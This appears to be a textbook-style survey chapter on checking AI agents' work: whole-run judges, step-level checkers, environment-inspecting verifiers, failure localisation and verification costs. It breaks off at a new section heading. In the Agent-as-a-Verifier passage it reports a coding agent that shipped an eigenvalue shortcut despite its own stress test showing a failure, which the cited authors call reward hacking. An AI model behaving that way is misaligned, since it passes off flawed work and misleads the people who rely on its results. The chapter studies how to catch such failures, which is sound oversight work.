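Most of the benefit comes from the first few comparisons. In a pool of 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing with one pivot raised this to 65.8%, three pivots to 66.2%, and comparing every pair to 67.4%. Comparing every pair gained 1.6 points over using one pivot but took five times as many comparisons.

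The method raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts. Always choosing the best attempt would have scored 92.1%. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%. In a test on pairs of robot videos, it picked the video showing more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary judge using the same model.

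On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among patches by three different models did only slightly better than using one of them alone. It solved 78.2% of the 500 tasks, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 76.8% for one of them, Claude Opus 4.5. The gain over Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.4 points, or 7 tasks, and errors in the benchmark's tests affect many more tasks than that.

Some companies do not reveal token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues work around this by having GPT-5.5 write out its reasoning, then having Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities are available, give a score based on that reasoning. This method picked the right run 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 gave the score itself.

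### From a ranking to a probability

A ranking always has a winner, even when every run is wrong. To decide whether to accept a run, a user needs to know how likely it is to be correct. GLEAN, the method Zhang and colleagues built for medical diagnosis, estimates this by checking each step against written clinical guidelines. A model says whether a step follows the guideline, and the rating s is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the simplest version, the evidence for the whole run is the sum

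S = Σ ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Three steps rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give S = 2.2 + 0 + 1.4 = 3.6. A simple statistical model fitted to labelled runs then turns S into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. If the estimate is too uncertain, GLEAN uses more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with likely alternatives.

GLEAN with these extra checks had an AUROC above 0.94 on three diseases. Using it to choose among several runs raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%. The guidelines were essential, because ratings that relied only on the model's own knowledge did not reliably separate correct runs from incorrect ones. The approach needs a field with good written guidelines and some labelled runs, so it might suit insurance claims and tax returns but would not suit a request to find a nice hotel.

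### Agent-as-a-Verifier: checks that someone can rerun

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that a score leaves nothing to inspect. Their system splits verification among six model roles. An extractor breaks the agent's work into claims, and a compiler lists what has to be true for each claim to hold. A critic looks for cases where every listed condition holds but the claim is still false, or where a condition would reject correct work. An oracle then proposes how to check each condition, an executor runs the check, and a judger reviews the result.

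No model can award a pass. An ordinary program combines the check results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. If a check crashes or cannot run, the claim does not pass. The compiler writes the conditions for the final result without seeing the agent's run, so the agent cannot make them easier to meet. The output is a certificate that lists each claim with its checks and the files needed to repeat them.

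In one task, an agent had to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and the corresponding eigenvector, faster than a standard library. The agent used a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices, and the benchmark passed the code after testing its correctness on one random matrix of each size. The executor tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the answer was wrong. That matrix is a certificate of the error, since anyone can run the code on it and check.

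Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as reward hacking. That label seems strong, since the matrix had entries around 10²³ and many users would never encounter one like it. But the agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure, and the agent delivered the code anyway.

Agent-as-a-Verifier and LLM-as-a-Verifier each chose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing attempts, so the choice could affect the result only on those. Using the same model, Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a passing attempt on 30 of the 36 and LLM-as-a-Verifier on 24. With a different model that reveals token probabilities, LLM-as-a-Verifier picked a passing attempt on about 28.

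Even that small lead is uncertain, because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed. A verifier that gave all five attempts the same verdict would score 36 out of 36. Breaking ties at random would give a fairer comparison.

In two of the six misses, the system checked the agent's work against files that the agent had produced. In two more, it read the task too literally and so rejected the only passing attempt. One of those attempts had imported sys, a basic Python module that the task did not list. In the last two, the system could not run the decisive check, for example because the check needed an image model that was not available.

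The system can also run while the agent is still working and return counterexamples for it to fix. This raised the number of tasks solved from 8 to 11 out of 12 on a sample of FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on CyberGym (finding inputs that crash vulnerable software). But these runs took about ten times as long, and on the first two benchmarks an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to keep working. An agent given the same extra time without the verifier might also have solved more tasks.

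Checking one finished run takes tens of minutes, while producing it took about three minutes and cost 2 cents. This makes sense only if a mistake would have serious consequences, or if the check replaces a longer human review.

### VeriCUA: looking at the environment

*VeriCUA* is narrower, since it judges agents that operate phones and computers. It first explores the device to find where the application keeps its data, then writes its rubric. It then reads files, queries databases or takes screenshots until it has determined whether each essential requirement was met or has used up its budget. Its access is read-only, so it cannot change the result it is judging.

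*VeriCUA*'s rules for evidence address the tendency to believe the agent. The verifier can use an agent's statement that it saved a note to decide where to look, but not as proof. A requirement passes only if the verifier has seen evidence in the file or application itself, and fails only if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise, the verifier abstains. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both a model-written script and a judge that saw the final screen passed the run, but *VeriCUA* found the extra videos in the phone's media store.

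These are the results on live environments, all with Gemini 3 Flash. An abstention counts as a rejection.

| Environment | False positive rate: single judge | False positive rate: model-written script | False positive rate: *VeriCUA* | Correct runs *VeriCUA* rejects | Runs it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 15% | 17% | 8% | 12% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktops) | 28% | 26% | 14% | 29% | 78% |
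| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 25% | 22% | 5% | 40% | 70% |

The single judge is a weak baseline because it saw only the final screenshot. The script is a stronger one, but *VeriCUA*'s false positive rate was still about half the script's on two environments and a quarter of it on the third. How often *VeriCUA* could reach a verdict depended mostly on whether it could read stored data. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases, without increasing false positives.

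The advantage is much smaller when only a recording of the run is available. On the 1,019 labelled runs in the OSReward set, *VeriCUA* was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for one call to the same model with OSReward's own prompt and 89.7% for one call to Claude Opus 4.8. On the 284 hard runs, exploration raised the accuracy of *VeriCUA*'s model from 57.0% to 70.4%, close to the 69.7% from one call to Opus 4.8. Exploring a recording can therefore make up for a weaker model on hard cases, but it cannot find evidence that is missing from the recording.

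*VeriCUA* makes about ten times as many calls as a single judge. It uses about 39,000 tokens a run on a live device (AndroidWorld) and at least 345,000 on a recording (OSReward), probably because a database row takes far fewer tokens than a series of screenshots. Anyone who controls the agent's environment should therefore save a snapshot of it after each run, because checking then takes fewer tokens and is more accurate.

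### Cost, coverage and evidence

| Design | Cost of checking | What it catches best | What it leaves for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 call, about 3,500 tokens on phone runs | Failures visible on the screen | A verdict and a short explanation |
| Universal Verifier | 65 calls for a run with 47 screenshots | Claims that the screenshots contradict, and side effects | A scored rubric with the relevant screenshots |
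| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 24 calls per comparison | The weaker of two attempts | A number |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Tens of minutes per run | Errors that appear only when the code runs | Checks that anyone can repeat |
| *VeriCUA* | Tens of calls, 39,000 tokens or more | Missing, unsaved or extra data | Each requirement with the file or screen that settled it |

A sensible approach is to start with a single call to a strong model, measure both of its error rates on labelled runs, and add only the parts that address its mistakes. If the model misses side effects, a separate pass can check for them with one more call. If it accepts claims that cannot be confirmed from the screen, reading the database will help more than a longer rubric.

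The evidence in the last column could be worth more than a few points of accuracy, because people still have to review what the verifier rejects. In the costed example, the better verifier sent 425 of 1,000 runs to reviewers at $10 each. If a list of failed requirements with the right screenshots halved the review time, it would save $2,125, or about $2 per run checked. The saving would disappear if reviewers trusted the list too much and missed more defects. A student could measure both effects by giving half the reviewers only the verdict and the other half the verdict and its evidence, then comparing their speed and mistakes.

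## Checking long tasks step by step

A judge that reads a finished run can reject it, but by then the user has paid for the whole run. Checking each step as the agent works could catch a mistake before it spreads. But small error rates add up over many steps, for the checker as well as for the agent.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong has a 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance of completing a 50-step run without an error. If one flag is enough to reject a run, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps will reject 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of error-free runs. To reduce that to 10%, the checker would have to wrongly flag only 0.21% of correct steps.

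If the checker catches 80% of errors, 71% of its flags would also be false alarms. A 50-step run contains 0.5 errors on average, so the checker would raise 0.4 true alarms per run, along with 0.99 false ones.

These figures assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. In practice, errors cluster on hard tasks. If the agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the rest, the average error rate is still 1%, but 68% of runs are free of errors. False alarms probably cluster too, because a checker that misreads a task may wrongly flag many steps of the same run.

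Agents also recover from errors. One that corrects half its mistakes in time would complete 78% of 50-step runs instead of 61%. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs in which people labeled every step. In the successful runs, 8% of customer-service steps and 14% of question-answering steps were wrong. A verifier that rejected every run with a wrong step would therefore reject many successful runs, even if it flagged only wrong steps. A flag does much less harm if it only makes the agent reconsider one action.

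Long runs are also harder to judge as a whole. Rosset and colleagues point out that a judge given only the last few screenshots can miss a decisive change earlier in the run, and that one early mistake can lower the score on several overlapping criteria.

### Where step labels come from

Training or testing a step checker requires steps with known labels. Fan and colleagues' annotators marked a step +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference (such as opening a valid link that returned an error), and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a wrong step, they gave −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps, with a kappa of 0.77.

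These annotators had computer science degrees, had passed a test, and could consult labels from three language models. When a different group relabelled 100 runs without the models' labels, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. That figure is the safer estimate of how reproducible the labels are. Less prepared annotators do worse, even on easy material. For *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) paid crowd workers to judge single steps of school arithmetic problems. All three workers agreed on only 973 of 1,975 steps, and the researchers discarded the rest.

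Rollouts score each step by computation instead of human annotation. The agent finishes the task several times from a given step, and the share of successful attempts estimates the chance of success from that point. Eight rollouts from every step of a 50-step run would take about 10,000 further steps, and each estimate would still have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. The score also depends on the agent, since a good step looks bad if the agent usually fails at the next one. Many actions cannot be repeated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file.

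A stronger model can rate steps far more cheaply, but it also makes mistakes. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of runs. Both it and the best open model leaned towards calling steps correct. Newer models may do better, but a teacher model's labels can't be assumed to be as good as an expert's.

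The method that takes the least effort labels every step of a successful run good and every step of a failed run bad. But human labelers marked 47% of the steps in failed customer-service runs as correct, and 64% in failed runs on a set of tool-calling tasks. Across the four task sets, this method would give roughly 20% to 37% of steps the opposite of their human label. With thousands of runs, a model may still learn something from such labels, because good steps are more common in successful runs, but the labels are unsuitable for testing a step checker.

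### From mathematics to agents

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a task. Researchers first developed the idea in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in 2022. The PRM800K dataset followed in 2023, with human labels for 800,000 steps of mathematical solutions, and other researchers soon used rollouts to avoid the labelling. Mathematics suits the method because the written solution contains everything the checker needs and a wrong line does no lasting damage.

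For agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict the value of a step, which it defines as

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = expected chance of final success after taking action aₜ in situation sₜ

Training minimises the squared difference between the model's prediction and an estimate of Q. *AgentPRM* calls Q "promise" and adds a measure of "progress", which accounts for how each step depends on the others. If an agent's chance of success falls from 60% to 20% after a search, the search was probably a mistake, even if the query looked sensible.

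Later work tries to avoid step labels and rollouts. Oh and colleagues start from the fact that reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to success more probable. They compare a model after this training with the same model before it:

A(s, a) = β × ln[π(a | s) ÷ π_ref(a | s)]

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to action a in situation s, π_ref is the earlier model's probability, and β is a constant. If training raised an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its score A is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β. If training reached its optimum, A equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the trained model's average choice in that situation. Nobody can confirm that a public model's training reached its optimum.

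Using the score to pick one of eight attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate on four agent benchmarks from 54.7% to 62.1%, where perfect picking would have given 67.5%. A 14-billion-parameter process reward model trained on multi-step reasoning reached only 54.9%, hardly better than picking at random, so reward models from mathematics may not work well on agent tasks. Oh and colleagues' method requires the weights of both models. They also chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, although they report that one fixed way also beat the alternatives. In retail customer service, the method's AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge scored 0.85 to 0.90 on three of the four agents.

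Researchers also use step scores to train agents. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes SWE-TRACE, which scores a coding agent's steps against rubrics. *AttnSR* (2026) divides the final reward among the steps according to how much attention the model gave each one, and cut interactions with a simulated science laboratory by 29.9%. *AttnSR* doesn't check the final reward, so its step scores are not evidence that the reward was correct.

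Step scores can help choose between finished runs. On GAIA, a set of research questions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a correct run for 56.6% of questions when it relied on its whole-run verdicts, and for 64.2% when it used step labels to choose among the runs it had passed. Fan and colleagues report gains for all five models they tried, but their percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, which would make DeepSeek's gain only four questions.

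### SWE-Verifier: checking only a few steps

In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) check a coding agent's next command before it runs. Their verifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run locally.

When the model acts as a gate, it reads the history and the proposed command and scores the command from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the command runs. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the same model acts as a selector, scoring all the candidates and running the best one. In the most accurate version, the model first writes a rubric for the command and then scores it in a separate call. A false alarm leads to only a few extra proposals, so the gate can raise many more false alarms than a checker that rejects whole runs and still be useful.

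The training data came from 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, the researchers sampled five commands from weaker and stronger models, discarded near-duplicates, and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then rated each command given its result. This produced 30,000 labelled commands from 6,000 steps, without human marking. The small model has to predict the result and the rating from the command alone. Because every step came from a successful run, the verifier may be less reliable once an agent is already in trouble.

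Zou and colleagues estimate the cost as follows. Let x be what an ordinary run spends on input (mostly rereading its own history) and y what it spends on output. The agent proposes n commands at a share c of the steps, and checking shortens the run by a share z. Repeated input costs α times the normal price, and β is the price of the verifier's output relative to the agent's. Then

cost = (1 − z){x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + gate cost

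Suppose an ordinary run costs 1, with x = 0.8, y = 0.2, α = 0.2 and β = 2. If the agent proposes three commands at every step, input costs 1.12, output 0.6 and verification 1.2, for a total of 2.92. Checking every step would have to shorten runs by 66% to break even, but the largest reduction Zou and colleagues observed was 19%. Checking 3.43% of steps with a free verifier would cost 1.02 by the formula, but the measured cost was 1.09. One possible reason is that the formula prices all steps the same, although late steps reread a longer history.

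They tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two agents. The whole-run method in this table runs the agent three times and uses LLM-as-a-Verifier to pick one of the runs. Costs are relative to running the agent without checking.

| Checking | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved (%) | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47 ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60 ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
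| Whole runs | 75.85 ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30 ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.27 ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67 ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.40 ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53 ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, by untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.93 ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60 ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, by SWE-Verifier | 77.20 ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27 ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier is convincingly cheaper than the other kinds of checking. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved as many tasks as whole-run checking for about a quarter of the cost. Each extra solved task cost as much as about 8 ordinary runs, compared with 188 for whole-run checking.

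The gain over no checking is less certain. On MiniMax-M2.7 it is 1.73 percentage points, or about nine tasks. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the 95% intervals for the gains are about −1.1 to 4.6 points on MiniMax-M2.7 and −0.4 to 3.8 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Luck is a less likely explanation because the two agents showed similar gains. But the researchers set the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 of the same 500 tasks, and Yu and colleagues showed that the benchmark's tests pass many wrong patches.

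Training also added little accuracy. The untrained model came within 0.3 points of SWE-Verifier on MiniMax-M2.7, though it called for alternatives at 12.6% of steps, compared with 3.4% for SWE-Verifier. A version trained to give scores without rubrics intervened at 0.45% of steps, or about 106 times in 500 runs, yet the agent solved seven more tasks with it than without any checking. Unless about one intervention in 15 rescued a run, some of that gain is luck.

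The cost figures assume that the small verifier runs for free. But the gate has to read each of the roughly 46 steps in a run along with a growing history, and the two-call version does this twice. If running the gate added 10% to the agent's bill, the overhead on MiniMax-M2.7 would rise from 9% to 19%, and each extra solved task would cost as much as 11 ordinary runs instead of 5. A student who repeats this work should measure the gate's computing time.

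A much simpler rule solved only three fewer tasks than SWE-Verifier, a difference well within the noise. In an earlier experiment, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.7 choose among five commands only in the closing steps of a task. It solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost, with 4% of steps checked. This was a single run, and the cost excludes the larger model that identified the closing steps. Most of the extra cost came from generating five candidates and having the agent's own model judge them. The obvious missing comparison is an untrained small model that checks three candidates whenever the agent is about to submit, which would need no gate.

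More checking can reduce the number of tasks solved. On the 202 tasks, the version without rubrics solved 72.3% when it intervened at 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when it chose every command. In another experiment, the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was told to make them diverse. It solved about 70% of tasks, five or six percentage points less than with no verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that inventing alternatives disrupted the agent's work as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

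### Finding the step that ruined the run

After a failure, a developer wants to know which step to fix. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one of their runs, the agent got stuck using a web browser, switched to a file tool and carried on, then invented a file path. They count the invented path as the critical failure, although an older benchmark, Who&When, had marked the browser problem.

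AgentRx writes constraints from the tools' specifications, any company policy, and the run so far. Each constraint has a test and a condition for when it applies. For example, when an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirts, the test counts the available T-shirts in the tool's reply. A program or a model runs the tests and logs every violation with its evidence. A model then uses the log to choose the critical step, and may dismiss a violation that turns out not to matter.

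The researchers labelled 170 failed runs by hand, at about 22 minutes per run. This table shows how often each method identified exactly the right step using GPT-5. The AgentRx figures use its best setting for each set.

| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed runs from two older benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
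| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

AgentRx is much less accurate on long runs, where people most want help. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once costs $0.18 a run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Constraint violations can also mislead the judge. In one run, the agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

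All these runs had failed, and the method assumes that a run has failed. Its accuracy therefore does not measure how often it would find a "critical failure" in a successful run. A student would have to test this before using the method as a verifier.

Later work has not clearly solved the problem. AgentScope, the system presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), converts a run into a graph of linked steps, checks it for ten kinds of failure, and chooses the failure that best explains the bad result. It identified the exact step at fault in 22% to 38% of Who&When runs, depending on the model and the subset. With GPT-5.1, it did no better on Who&When than a simple judge that read the run one step at a time. On the researchers' own set of 303 runs, it scored 28% to 35%, while simple judges scored 1% to 18%. But that comparison favours AgentScope, because those runs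 contain planted faults of the same ten kinds it looks for.

Some of the apparent errors come from disagreement about which step to mark. A failure can start at one step, become visible at another, and settle the result at a third. Who&When usually marks the start, whereas AgentScope picks the step that did most to cause the failure. Anyone who reports localisation accuracy should say which step the labellers marked.

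An approximate location may still save a reviewer time. At best, AgentScope came within three steps of the planted fault in 54% of runs. A reviewer of a 50-step run could read the seven steps around its guess, then the other 43 if the fault was not there. She would read about 27 steps on average, provided she recognised the fault. This saving has to outweigh the computation and time AgentScope uses, which for one 120-step run were 242 model calls and more than 12 minutes.

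### Reading a shortened record

The simplest way to reduce the work of checking a long run is to show the verifier less of it. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects the verdicts. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks and hid part of each record by merging several operations into one, showing only the result of work the agent had delegated, or replacing part of the earlier history with a marker. The run itself and the correct verdict stayed the same.

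They then looked only at cases that a verifier had judged correctly from the full record. Across seven models and four prompting methods, verifiers lost 31.0% of these correct verdicts when operations were merged, 30.9% when delegated work was hidden, and 20.3% when history was cut.

The prompt affected how often lost correct verdicts became wrong answers rather than abstentions. When operations were merged, a verifier that only gave a verdict lost 16.4% of its correct verdicts, and almost all of those became wrong. A verifier that first had to say whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34.5%, but only 10.6% became wrong and the other 24.0% became abstentions. The second verifier lost more correct verdicts but may be safer to use, because users know to look further when it abstains.

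The study's main measure ignores any wrong verdicts that a shorter record might correct, so these percentages are not falls in accuracy. Some of the loss also comes from models answering inconsistently. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names of the hidden actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the full details recovered 74% to 83%. In the main experiment, full restoration recovered 85.5%, so missing evidence seems to explain most of the loss.

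Hiding a quarter of the eligible evidence reduced the number of correct verdicts by 17% to 24%, and hiding three quarters reduced it by 21% to 31%, so a modest cut can cause most of the loss. However, this study deleted the history it cut, and a summary that kept the important values might do better. For the rebooking, such a summary would keep the booking number, the new date, the fee and the customer's consent, and drop the flight listings.

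The value of shortening the record depends on how much a mistake costs. In the earlier costed example, one extra percentage point of false positives would cost more than making the verifier free would save. A shortened record makes more sense for a verifier that costs several dollars a run, but the full record should remain available. Letting the verifier request missing details was not enough on its own, since verifiers with that option still lost 18% to 25% of their correct verdicts. A safer design would automatically show the full record whenever the verifier abstains, and check a random sample of its confident verdicts against the full record to find mistakes it made without abstaining.

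## Cutting the price of each check and deciding what to escalate

A user can make a check cheaper by shortening the record, switching to a smaller model, putting several criteria in one call, combining weak verifiers, or reading the internal state of a model that is already running. Each method loses some accuracy, so a cheap check usually also needs a rule for which cases to escalate to a more expensive check or a person.

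### How fast prices are falling

In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the price of finding errors in economics papers. They had used AI to write 1,000 papers on public policies and could not afford to have people review them all. Their benchmark, CRED, plants errors of listed types in papers and measures recall, the share of those errors that a verifier finds. Eighteen months earlier, the first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five out of six errors, and in July one of them, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%.

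The lowest price of a check with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of one with 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. But these checks are weak. A verifier with 50% recall accepts half of the papers that contain one error, so even if it never raised a false alarm, its acceptance would only double the odds that a paper is sound. At 20% recall, acceptance would raise the odds by a quarter at most.

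The 99% figure applies to papers with a single planted error, and recall was lower when a paper contained several. It has no matching false alarm rate because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5. The missing rate matters because an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers and severe errors in 842, according to an *Economist* article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). If a verifier flags every paper, its user needs reliable confidence scores to decide what people should read. Those scores were too poorly calibrated to show when human review was unnecessary.

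### Smaller verifiers

How much accuracy a small model loses depends on what it has to read. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,458 outputs, each against one criterion, and then tested 18 models. They scored the models on balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (a + b)/2, where a is the false positive rate and b is the false negative rate.

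| Judge | Research reports (about 7,100 tokens) | Coding runs (about 49,400 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each set | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The 9-billion-parameter model is 7 points behind the best model on reports and 18 points behind on coding runs. A better prompt may close some of that gap. Telling Qwen3.5-27B to require explicit and complete evidence raised its score on coding runs by 11.8 points, but lowered the score of a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2. These tests used only a fifth of the data, or about 170 coding criteria, so anyone choosing a prompt this way should confirm the gain on new runs.

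Some small models need training before they are useful as verifiers. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), a Qwen3 model that had not been fine-tuned accepted almost every failed coding run, and 9.6% of its replies had no readable verdict. After fine-tuning, every reply had a readable verdict, and the model was considerably less biased towards acceptance.

An even cheaper option is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges. Jev made about 5,000 judgements for 6 cents. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The judges assessed essays, chat replies and other short texts,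 so the result may not hold for a 50,000-token agent run, but repeating the test on one would cost very little.

### Several criteria in one call

A judge that checks m criteria separately reads the whole record m times. If the record has L tokens and each criterion adds r tokens, separate calls use m(L + r) tokens and a single call uses L + mr. With 20 criteria of 300 tokens each, checking a 49,400-token coding run takes 994,000 tokens in separate calls and 55,400 in a single call, about 18 times fewer. For a 500-token essay, the saving is only 2.5-fold. Discounts on repeated input shrink both savings.

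In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) at LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, and the legal AI company Harvey compared judging a task's whole rubric in one call with judging one criterion at a time. They used their own benchmark, on which an agent attempted 40 legal tasks with 2,348 criteria in total, and treated Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on individual criteria as the ground truth. Judging the whole rubric in one call cost about a tenth as much but agreed with those verdicts less often.

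DeepSeek V4 Flash came fairly close to Opus. When judging criteria one at a time, it passed 10.7% of those that Opus had failed, and when judging them together, it passed 15.6%. A stricter prompt lowered these figures to 9.5% and 14.2%. The companies estimate that DeepSeek V4 Flash costs 60 to 1,000 times less than frontier verifiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also cheaper than Opus, but it passed 48.4% of the failed criteria one at a time and 34.7% together, which would make it dangerous in legal work.

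No lawyer labelled the criteria, so these figures measure agreement with Opus, not accuracy. A mistake that DeepSeek and Opus both make counts as a success. A task passes only if all its criteria pass, and many tasks have more than 50, so errors on single criteria add up, as errors on single steps do.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy against human labels and found that the effect of batching depended on the material. The effects were small and mixed on research reports, but on coding runs all six models they tested lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. The evidence in a coding run is spread over many tool calls and edits, and the judge has to find several sets of evidence at once.

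Grouping criteria that need the same evidence may avoid this loss. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built Sauron, a verifier that groups criteria this way and then fetches only the relevant parts of the record. They tested it on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 human-labelled criteria. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that the verifier catches with the share of its objections that are right. Sauron scored 0.96 at $2.98 a run, while the best alternative scored 0.92 at $3.88. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65 at $0.76.

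Sanayei and colleagues then removed parts of Sauron to measure how each affected cost and accuracy. Investigating every criterion separately cost 63% more and was slightly less accurate. Skipping the step that checks each claim against its source cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03. Hiding the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15 without reducing the cost. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figures may differ for other agents.

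### Combining weak verifiers

Several cheap verifiers might replace one expensive verifier if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and model judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and its most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models picked a right answer 69.1% of the time, while Weaver picked one 87.7% of the time. Picking a right answer whenever there was one would have scored 91.9%.

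Weaver does better than an average because it gives more weight to accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy with very few labels. It first turns each score into a yes or no and drops the worst verifiers. If verifiers i and j make mistakes independently, then

P(both accept) = p(1 − bᵢ)(1 − bⱼ) + (1 − p)aᵢaⱼ

where p is the base rate, which Weaver estimates from labels on about 1% of the questions. The left side needs no labels. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, and Weaver searches for the error rates that best fit all these equations. It then combines the votes on each answer into a probability that the answer is correct.

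Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of correct ones. If they err independently, an output that both accept has a 97% chance of being correct. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is 87%, the same as with one verifier, but Weaver's formula would still give 97%.

Real verifiers share many mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on rating tasks, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. No panel of judges did significantly better than its most accurate member. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models' errors overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors that either model made, those figures are still well above the 4%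 and 7% or so expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers also takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues distilled Weaver into a model of about 400 million parameters, trained to predict Weaver's combined score. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut computation from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, a 97% reduction. They report a reduction of 99.97%, which would make sense if that figure covers only verification and the two totals also include writing the answers. They trained and tested the small model on different parts of the same question set, so it would have to be tested again, and probably retrained, for agent runs.

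### Reading a model's activations

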